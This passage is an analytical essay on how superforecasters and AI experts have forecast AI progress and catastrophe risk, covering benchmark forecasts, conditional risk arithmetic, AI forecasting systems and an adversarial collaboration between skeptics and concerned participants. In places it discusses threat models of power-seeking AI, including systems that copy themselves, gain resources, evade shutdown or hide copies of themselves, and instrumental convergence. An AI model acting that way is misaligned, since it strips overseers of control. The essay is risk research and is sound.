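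FrontierMath allows a rough check. According to Murphy and colleagues, the best score was about 1% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025, which is a gain of 1.8 points a month, or a 22-fold rise in the odds over ten months. Continuing each trend gives these projections:

| Date | Straight line | Odds growing by a constant factor | Median expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 34% | 77% | 31% | 40% |
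| September 2026 | 50% | 98% | Not asked | 94% |
| End of 2027 | 77% | Almost 100% | 55% | Not yet known |

The panel's forecast for 2025 looks like a straight-line projection, which fits Todd's explanation. But its forecast for 2027 was far below even the straight line, so thinking in percentage points can't be the main reason. Panelists must also have expected a slowdown. The logarithmic rule was also unreliable, since its projection was much too high for 2025 before coming close in 2026. Both projections relied on only two earlier scores, so either could have been badly wrong.

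Another explanation is that forecasters assumed slow growth in the inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI's model includes spending on the largest training runs and improvements in algorithms, and Hadshar compares Epoch AI's figures for both with those implied by the 2022 forecasts. The algorithm figures are the factor by which efficiency grows each year.

| Yearly growth | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
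|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |

The superforecasters' range implies that spending would grow only 5- to 15-fold between 2024 and 2050. Some thought the industry would soon run short of readily available funding or of text to train on. Others expected cheaper computing to replace extra spending. Putting the superforecasters' figures into the model, Hadshar found that the median date for AI that transforms the economy moved from 2036 to 2065. The experts' figures moved it to 2052.

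These assumptions were low compared with past trends, but there are two problems with using them to explain the benchmark errors. First, the spending forecasts cover 26 years, and nobody expects spending to grow by 90% a year for that long, so they do not show what participants expected by 2025. Epoch AI's figures also draw on research that appeared after the tournament closed. Second, the experts assumed nearly the same slow growth in spending as the superforecasters and still made better benchmark forecasts. Low growth assumptions could help explain why both groups underestimated progress, but they explain little of the difference in accuracy between the groups. Nobody has published a test of whether participants who assumed faster growth also forecast higher scores.

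Participants may not have relied on such models at all. The model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 from the superforecasters' own inputs, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. The corresponding figures for the experts were 65% and 16%. The superforecasters' low overall estimate was therefore mostly not due to their assumptions about spending and algorithms.

### How many separate mistakes?

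Each missed benchmark may not be independent evidence against the superforecasters. If the four questions from 2022 were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make progress this fast on all four about a 1 in 32,000 event according to the superforecasters and a 1 in 500 event according to the experts. That would favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1.

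But the questions were not independent. The same large language models took most of these tests, and a better model usually scores higher on all of them. Epoch AI notes that scores on the AI Digest survey's benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. If a single surprise about language models decided all four results, they count as little more than one question, and the evidence favors the experts by a factor of only about two to four. The right factor is probably closer to that than to 65. The Olympiad gold might count as partly separate, since it came later and owed much to models that reason at length before answering.

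The newer results also add fewer separate mistakes than it seems, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and the Navier–Stokes solution all reflect the same faster progress since 2024. Revenue is somewhat more independent, since it also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. A fair count might be three surprises: how far language models would improve after 2022, how much progress would speed up after 2024, and how much people would pay for the results. These are still serious mistakes, particularly as the second came after forecasters had seen the first. But experts made the second mistake too, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast of time horizons that its author found too cautious by early March. Nearly all the evidence that experts predict AI progress better than superforecasters therefore comes from the first surprise.

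## If they underestimated AI progress, how far should their risk estimates rise?

An estimate of the risk from AI combines two judgments: how likely AI is to become very capable soon, and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. The missed benchmark forecasts are evidence that superforecasters put the first probability too low. They are much weaker evidence about the second. If R stands for rapid AI progress and C for a catastrophe, the total risk is

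P(C) = P(R) × P(C | R) + P(not R) × P(C | not R)

If AI could cause a catastrophe only when progress is rapid, a forecaster who doubled her probability of rapid progress should also double her estimate of the total risk. If slow progress is also somewhat dangerous, her new estimate should be less than twice the old one.

### Slow and rapid progress

The ninth LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked for both parts. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe. The conditional figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the unconditional ones from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

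| AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Suppose these two scenarios are the only possibilities. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she then learns that AI is moving faster than she thought and raises the 20% to 60%, her risk estimate rises to 6.8%. Tripling her probability of rapid progress therefore doesn't quite double her estimate of the risk. The largest possible increase is fivefold, from 2% to 10%, for someone who had ruled out rapid progress and then became certain of it.

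In practice, estimates have less room to rise than that, because hardly anyone starts out giving rapid progress a zero chance. In the two-scenario version, the experts' unconditional 5% corresponds to a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, and becoming certain of it would only double their estimate, to 10%.

LEAP also has a moderate scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert in 2025 gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. With those weights, the risk under moderate progress has to be about 4.4% for the overall risk to be 5%. That is a sensible figure between the 2% risk under slow progress and the 10% under rapid progress, so the answers are reasonably consistent, although medians don't have to be.

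The survey asked forecasters what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best description at the end of 2030, so the 23% is not quite a probability. A forecaster who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have given the same answer as one who thought there was a 23% chance that everybody would. A reader objected when the Forecasting Research Institute presented the answers as chances.

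Since the ninth survey closed, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is hard to reconcile with the slow scenario. If we drop that scenario and split the probability evenly between the other two, the experts' estimate rises from 5% to about 7%.

### The superforecasters' own conditional estimates

The institute's summary of the ninth survey gives catastrophe figures only for experts. The closest substitute for superforecasters is a survey about extinction, run from November 2022 to February 2023, after the 2022 tournament. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. AGI here meant AI that can cheaply replace all human labor, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) gives the chances of AGI, and Hadshar's earlier summary gives the risks.

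| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AI extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| AI extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

For the superforecasters, the AGI scenario contributes 0.13 × 1% = 0.13 percentage points to the total. The remaining 0.095 points must come from the other 87% of cases, which makes the risk in those cases about 0.11%. Now raise the chance of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 70%, which is roughly what superforecasters' 2026 forecasts suggest, though for a different definition of AGI:

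0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 0.11% ≈ 0.73%

That is a little over three times the original figure. Certainty about AGI would raise the estimate to 1%, still half the experts' unconditional estimate. If the better-known median of 0.38% rises by the same factors, it becomes about 1.2% with a 70% chance of AGI and 1.7% with certainty.

Over the whole century, nearly all of the gap between the two groups came from what they thought would happen after AGI arrived. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' 20% chance of AGI and changed nothing else, their estimate would have risen from 0.225% to 0.29%. If they had kept their own 13% and adopted the experts' risk figures, it would have risen to about 1.65%. The groups also disagreed about how soon AI could become dangerous, which matters a lot for risk by 2030 or 2050. This fits with a later, closer exchange among 22 people run by the Forecasting Research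 Institute. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they expected even one of the best questions due to resolve by 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap.

These calculations are rough. The survey did not reward accuracy or define extinction, and medians need not fit the formula. The superforecasters also gave the same 1% when asked to assume explosive economic growth instead of AGI, though they thought such growth much less likely. Many of them may have written 1% to mean "small". Certainty about AGI would barely double their estimate if they meant 0.5%, but would multiply it by almost seven if they meant 1.5%.

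The tournament didn't collect conditional estimates of catastrophe, but we can use the fivefold ratio from the LEAP experts. Suppose the superforecasters assumed a 10% chance of rapid progress when they estimated a 2.13% risk of catastrophe by 2100. The risk would then be about 1.5% under slow progress and 7.6% under rapid progress. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 60% would raise the total risk to about 5%.

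### Should the second part rise too?

The calculation so far has kept the risk after AGI fixed, but that risk could be higher if AGI arrives earlier. One reason is that there would be more years before 2100 in which things could go wrong. If the superforecasters pictured AGI arriving around 2060, their estimates of 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200 both come to between 0.02% and 0.025% a year. If it arrives in 2035 instead, the same yearly risk adds up to about 1.5% by 2100.

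Faster progress also leaves governments and companies less time to prepare. The Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel agreed on this but disagreed about whether the result could kill a tenth of humanity or more. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The same mistake may have lowered both parts of the superforecasters' estimate. Someone who thinks AI usually disappoints may find it hard to imagine a really capable system, even when asked to assume one. She would then answer a question about AGI while picturing something closer to a better chatbot. If that happened, the 1% is also too low, and the true correction is larger than any calculated above. We can't work out how much larger from the benchmarks they underestimated, because we can't tell much from a test score about whether a capable system would kill people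 or whether anyone could stop it.

Correcting for underestimated AI progress therefore raises the superforecasters' risk estimate from 0.38% to between 1% and 2%. Raising it further, to 6% or 20%, requires a separate argument about what AGI would do.

### How superforecasters have revised since 2022

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046. To count, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. Participants also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, while the five AI experts who answered gave 9%, 46% and 87%.

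The superforecasters' answers about AGI in 2022 depended so much on the question that it is hard to tell what they believed. Hadshar points out that those who put a 21% chance on Bostrom agreeing by 2050 that AGI exists belonged to the group that then gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070.

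By the spring of 2026, superforecasters' AGI forecasts were close to the experts'. The eighth LEAP survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost every non-physical task, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year it would happen was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

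Each group reaches even odds of AGI later than these dates, because it also allows a one-in-five chance that AGI won't arrive this century. For the experts, who gave 2065 as the date with a 75% chance, the even-odds year works out at about 2057.

The 2060 and 2047 estimates also used different definitions and came from different people. The clearest evidence that superforecasters revised their views comes from a question about AI's likely impact by 2040, which the same people answered twice, nine months apart. In mid-2025, the most common answer was that AI would rank with credit cards (38%). By the spring of 2026, the most common answer was that it would rank with electricity (43%).

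Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for signs of global catastrophe, also moved its forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 during 2026, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

The gap over risk has also closed for smaller disasters, and superforecasters are now slightly more worried than experts. In the ninth LEAP survey, they gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Superforecasters and experts both thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. They mostly had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

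That is weak evidence about an event that would kill 16 million times as many people, and the gap on catastrophe may well remain. LEAP's forecasts are hard to compare with those from 2022 in any case, because LEAP asked about catastrophe rather than extinction and has a much broader panel of experts. The median LEAP expert gave a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, while the tournament's AI experts gave 12%. Even assuming rapid progress, the LEAP experts gave only 10%. So if the LEAP groups' forecasts turn out to be close, it may be partly because FRI recruited less worried experts.

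### Revising in advance

If superforecasters keep revising in the same direction, an outsider might reasonably adopt the higher number now. Your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, weighted by how likely each is. If you put a risk at 1% but feel sure that you will put it at 2% next year, your estimate should already be 2%.

You can still think your next revision will probably be upward, as long as the possible fall is bigger than the possible rise. For example, a 1% estimate is consistent with a 70% chance of rising to 1.3% and a 30% chance of falling to 0.3%, since 0.7 × 1.3% + 0.3 × 0.3% = 1%. For a rare disaster, though, the estimate should usually fall a little with each safe year and occasionally jump up. Forecast dates for AGI should likewise move later as time passes without AGI. A long run of rising probabilities and earlier dates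 therefore suggests that forecasters are reacting too little to each piece of news.

The principle also applies to deferring to forecasters. An outsider who would trust the superforecasters of 2028 more than today's, because they will have seen more of AI, should now adopt her best guess of what they will say. If she thinks they are equally likely to put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% or 1.6%, her own estimate should be 1%.

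However, the run of revisions isn't very long. If there have been three separate surprises about AI since 2022, and each was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four. The known revisions are also about how fast AI will progress. Superforecasters could keep predicting earlier dates for AGI without changing their estimate of the probability of extinction given AGI.

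On a more favorable reading of the same facts, superforecasters are good because they are skilled at revising their forecasts promptly. The IARPA contest rewarded this skill, and on the question about AI's impact, the superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as far as the experts did in nine months. A group that starts out too skeptical and corrects itself may be a better guide than one that was right for reasons it can't apply to the next question.

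This is a fair defense of superforecasters, but not of their 0.38% estimate. They last updated it on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't include anything they have learned since. The defense also doesn't explain why they made a similar mistake twice. A forecaster who has fully corrected for a surprise should be too high about as often as too low in the next forecast. Superforecasters seem to learn quickly from AI progress, but still a little too slowly to keep up with it.

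An outsider who raises her risk estimate further could overshoot, since the people who expected the fastest progress have been wrong too. Todd found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that it would have worked fairly well to assume that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to 18. That rule is useful for forecasting AI capabilities, but nobody has an equivalent for extinction risk.

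### AI forecasters give higher estimates

AI systems now make forecasts too, and some put the risk well above the experts' figure. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by four AI models. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale. FRI repeats this every week and takes the median.

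| AI catastrophe | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

These estimates matter because the argument for trusting AI forecasters resembles the argument for trusting superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions from standard data series, such as share prices, and from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the questions from prediction platforms.

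However, the systems that reached parity differ from those on the AIRO dashboard. The ones FRI names were submitted by Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, and can combine several models with extra tools. For the dashboard, FRI chose general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic for their overall capability. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are only about six months behind the specialized ones, so this difference may not matter for long.

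In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the parity finding. It objects that FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024 and has since used statistics to extend the comparison. It adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated, while superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy the market prices they can see. In an earlier FRI test, one OpenAI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

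Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies, so it stands to lose business if AI can do the same work. But most of its objection is about how FRI designed the comparison, and FRI itself warns that the 2024 baseline becomes less reliable over time. FRI also stands to gain from the finding, which helps to justify AIRO.

Newer evidence suggests that AI systems now forecast nearly as well as professional forecasters. Good Judgment cited the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had beaten AI systems "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was true in mid-2025, when the best team of bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance, although humans still took the top four individual places.

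Superforecasters did not expect AI to catch up with them so soon. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, their median date for AI beating them on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many who gave early dates thought the result would mean little, because many of the questions favor AI that can look up data.

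If accuracy on short-range questions were enough to justify deferring to a forecaster, an outsider would have as much reason to adopt AIRO's 12.3% estimate for catastrophe as the superforecasters' 2.13%. Nobody knows whether skill at predicting things like share prices and sports results carries over to forecasts about the end of the century, either for AI systems or for people. AIRO's four models are also not independent, since they come from two companies and can all find the published estimates of AI risk online. Even so, their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

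Alexander also reports that, about a year earlier, FRI had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens. The researchers he spoke to thought AI was still worse at these than the best superforecasters. This is a problem for using AI forecasters on the second part of the risk estimate, which is a conditional question.

AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress, as superforecasters do. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the models on AIRO forecast too little progress, their risk estimates should rise as well, but again by a limited amount. When FRI had each model assume that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance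 of catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

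## Do superforecasters know too little about AI, or do they reason differently?

In their forecasts for the whole century, superforecasters and AI experts disagree mostly about what will happen once AI is very capable. Superforecasters may be less worried because they know too little about AI to see the danger. If so, those who study the subject and debate it with specialists for long enough should raise their estimates. FRI's smaller follow-up to the 2022 tournament comes closest to testing this.

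### Eight weeks of study and argument

The follow-up, in April and May 2023, brought together 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 people who were worried about AI. FRI recruited the concerned group, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, mainly through Open Philanthropy. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a much closer exchange than the tournament's comment threads. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent and had to summarize that person's views. The skeptics also did extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The skeptics worked a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group.

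Participants estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered extinction and any collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is broader than the tournament's definition of extinction, but it still excludes any disaster from which humanity recovers.

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups still didn't overlap at the end, when the most worried skeptic gave 2% and the least worried concerned participant gave 2.4%. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously that spring.

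This is decent evidence that the skeptics weren't simply unfamiliar with the arguments. It is weaker because FRI picked skeptics who had put the risk below 1% in the tournament, which left out any superforecasters whom the arguments had already persuaded. Failing to agree is also fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scientists were asked whether working with an opponent had shifted anyone's beliefs, about 34% described a shift, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scientists had new studies to look at, while FRI's participants mostly had each other's opinions.

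The skeptics and the concerned group could mostly state each other's case. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups' lists mostly matched. However, a reader of its summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's case left out that group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. In the 2022 tournament, according to Hadshar, superforecasters were about as good as experts at predicting what experts would say. They seem to have known what the experts believed, though perhaps not all of the reasons.

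### Is the disagreement only about the last survivors?

As in the tournament, some skeptics gave low numbers because killing everyone is so hard. FRI checked how much this mattered by asking for the chance that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32%, which is 32 times the skeptics' 1%. For existential catastrophe, it was about 170 times as high. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains part of the gap, but most people on the two sides would still disagree even if the last survivors were easy to kill.

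The skeptics also expected AI to become powerful. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

The skeptics expected this long delay partly because they thought some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or because people decide against it. Some of these reasons are technical, and knowing more about robotics might change the skeptics' minds about them. Others are guesses about how people and institutions will behave.

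The two groups' estimates were much closer together for a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. The set included extinction, AI halving the population, and AI causing average well-being to fall below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
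| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods. The skeptics clearly didn't think AI was harmless, and much of the disagreement is about timing. But some of the agreement arises because the question groups very different outcomes together, so a person who expects misery and a person who expects extinction can give the same answer. The skeptics' median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, while the other group's was 12%. Forecasts for 3023 also deserve very little weight if forecasts for 2100 are already hard to trust.

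### What would change their minds?

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement and resolve by 2030. Participants forecast the most promising of these and also said how high they would put the risk of existential catastrophe if each event happened. Some of the median answers were:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: skeptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
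|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% | 0.12% | 25% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| AI causes two major disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
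| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |

The skeptics expected slightly more progress from AI in coding and mathematics than the concerned group did. The mathematics question included the Millennium Prize Problems, but according to the participants' own forecasts, a solution to one would not make the typical person on either side much more worried. This is evidence against the idea that the skeptics were calm only because they underestimated AI's future abilities.

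The two groups did disagree about how far AI would transform the economy. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten would raise their risk estimates if it happened, eight would lower them and four would not change them. One concerned participant gave a 60% chance of catastrophe if the growth happens, because it would show that AI is powerful. Another gave 1%, because it would show that people can control AI. If specialists draw opposite conclusions from the same fact, teaching superforecasters more facts may not bring them to one answer.

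One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or an evaluator like it, would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI illustrates its effect with a skeptic who put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find these abilities, the skeptic would move to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If they don't, the skeptic would hardly move and the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%, leaving a gap of 19.2 points. The two of them gave the finding a combined probability of about 22%. The gap they should expect in 2030 is therefore

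0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

or about one point less than before. Most of this expected narrowing comes from the concerned participant worrying less if nothing alarming turns up.

Even the most alarming news would leave the groups with very different estimates. In the question about two disasters, the first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years of the first, had to kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. After both, the median skeptic would still put the risk at only 1.3%. The two groups can share a lot of evidence about AI in 2030 and still disagree by a factor of ten about the risk by the end of the century.

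Each group mostly trusted people who reason as it does. If prominent safety researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would lower its estimate to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. The skeptics would change their estimates if other superforecasters did, probably because they expected that only good evidence could persuade people whose judgment they respect.

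These answers are only a rough guide to what would change anyone's mind. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk given the two disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. Several of them also changed their estimates during the project because of new attention from policymakers, although the group had mostly said that particular AI policies would make little difference.

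In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) studied more systematically which questions matter. They turned interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters (one without the official title) then rated how much they would learn from each answer about the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. A question's score is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. For example, suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event would raise her estimate to 3.4% and its absence would lower it to 0.4%, the question of whether it will happen scores nearly 10%.

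The superforecasters' top-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response will be ineffective. A question about machines matching human intelligence scored only 0.14%. The experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had succeeded in making AI safe. For the years up to 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But the sample was only eight people. All the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were skeptical, so McCaslin and colleagues can't separate the effects of forecasting skill or technical training from those of opinion.

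### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has split the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises, which makes it easier to see where superforecasters disagree. His argument concerns systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand the world well enough to gain power over it. Open Philanthropy, his employer, paid for superforecasters to review the argument. The table shows their combined forecasts from May 2023, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

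| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
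| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six are true | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which are mostly about AI technology. Their probabilities for these premises multiply to 42%, and his multiply to 21%. For the last three premises, the product is 0.5% for them and 25% for him. If they had kept their own probabilities for the first three and adopted his for the rest, their overall estimate would have been about 10%, twice his.

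So these superforecasters gave a low number mostly because they thought people would contain the damage, not because they thought powerful AI was far away or easy to make safe. Containment depends partly on technical facts that a specialist might know better, such as whether a system could hide copies of itself. But it also depends on how governments and companies would respond, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that. The last premise is partly a value judgment about how bad it would be for humans to lose control permanently. By contrast, *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, traces disagreement about existential risk to beliefs about cause and effect rather than to moral values.

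The superforecasters' estimates for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. People who give high answers on one premise may also give high answers on the others, in which case multiplying the group's estimates would give too low a total. Some may also have felt that 0.2% was too low, even though the multiplication gave that result.

Carlsmith moved only a little toward the superforecasters' view. The arguments in their reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their numbers alone on long-range questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does. This last reason is a good one, because learning that people disagree with you should change your view only if you didn't expect it. It would be more convincing if he had written down beforehand what he expected superforecasters to say.

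### Precedent and mechanism

In their written reasons, the skeptics usually started from how the world has worked so far. They argued that humanity has survived for a very long time, new technology takes years to spread, and people respond when something starts to hurt them. They also argued that extinction would require a long chain of events. Somebody would have to build an AI system with dangerous goals and enough power to act on them, and then everyone's attempts to stop it would have to fail. One skeptic compared fears about AI with earlier fears about Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug.

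The concerned group started from how a system much more capable than people would probably behave. Whatever its goal, such a system is more likely to achieve it if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The system might take land and energy that people need, or kill people because they could interfere, even if it had no hostility toward them. On this view, disaster is the default outcome, and preventing it would require solving a technical problem that nobody has solved.

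The skeptics replied that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, that a system trained on human writing would probably pick up human values, and that a truly intelligent system might have better things to do than hoard resources. An FRI moderator answered that almost anything it might prefer to do would also require resources, and that it could kill people as a side effect, for instance by cooling the planet to help its data centers. The skeptic in this exchange accepted that such outcomes were possible but thought people worried about AI found them much easier to imagine than the many harmless ones.

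A concerned participant noticed that both groups were multiplying the chances of a series of conditions, but one group listed conditions for disaster and the other listed conditions for survival. If disaster requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If instead survival requires five things to go right, each with the same 60% chance, the chance of survival is about 8% and the risk is about 92%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which outcome is assumed to need the long list of conditions. People can also make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, particularly if they forget that the steps tend to happen together.

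The choice of reference class can determine the answer in the same way. A common rule for estimating the chance of a rare event is to add one to the number of times it happened, add two to the number of times it could have happened, and divide the first by the second. The counts below are illustrative.

| Reference class | Times it happened | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 75-year periods in human history that ended in extinction | 0 of 4,000 | 0.025% |
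| Major technologies that wiped out humanity | 0 of 100 | 1% |
| Large mammals that died out after humans reached their continent | 60 of 100 | 60% |

Someone who starts from a 0.025% chance of extinction needs evidence about 80 times as likely if AI will destroy humanity as if it won't, just to reach 2%. Someone who starts from 60% needs evidence nearly as strong in the other direction to get down to 2%, so the two could read the same papers and still give very different estimates.

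It seems unreasonable to rely entirely on any one of these classes. Giving the mammals even a 5% weight adds three percentage points to the total, more than almost any skeptic's estimate. A skeptic can fairly reply that 5% is too much, because people build and test AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence on what humans were like. But that is an argument about mechanisms. We can't use base rates alone to decide which base rate to use, so the skeptics also need a theory of how AI will behave, even if they don't spell it out.

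The skeptics' best objection to the concerned group is that long theoretical arguments about the future have a bad record, and that nobody can yet check most of this one. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so the concerned group may argue at length because of what it predicts, not out of bad habit. Another reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that it doesn't make such arguments more reliable. This second reader thought that supporters of an argument should worry if it fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions. The reader also thought that safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because their work is enormously important if they are right.

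The concerned group's best objection is that humanity has never lived alongside something more capable than itself, so having survived ice ages and epidemics is weak evidence that it would survive AI. Insisting on a real demonstration of the risk first is sensible when mistakes are recoverable, but it would be dangerous if the first clear demonstration came too late.

### Would more knowledge close the gap?

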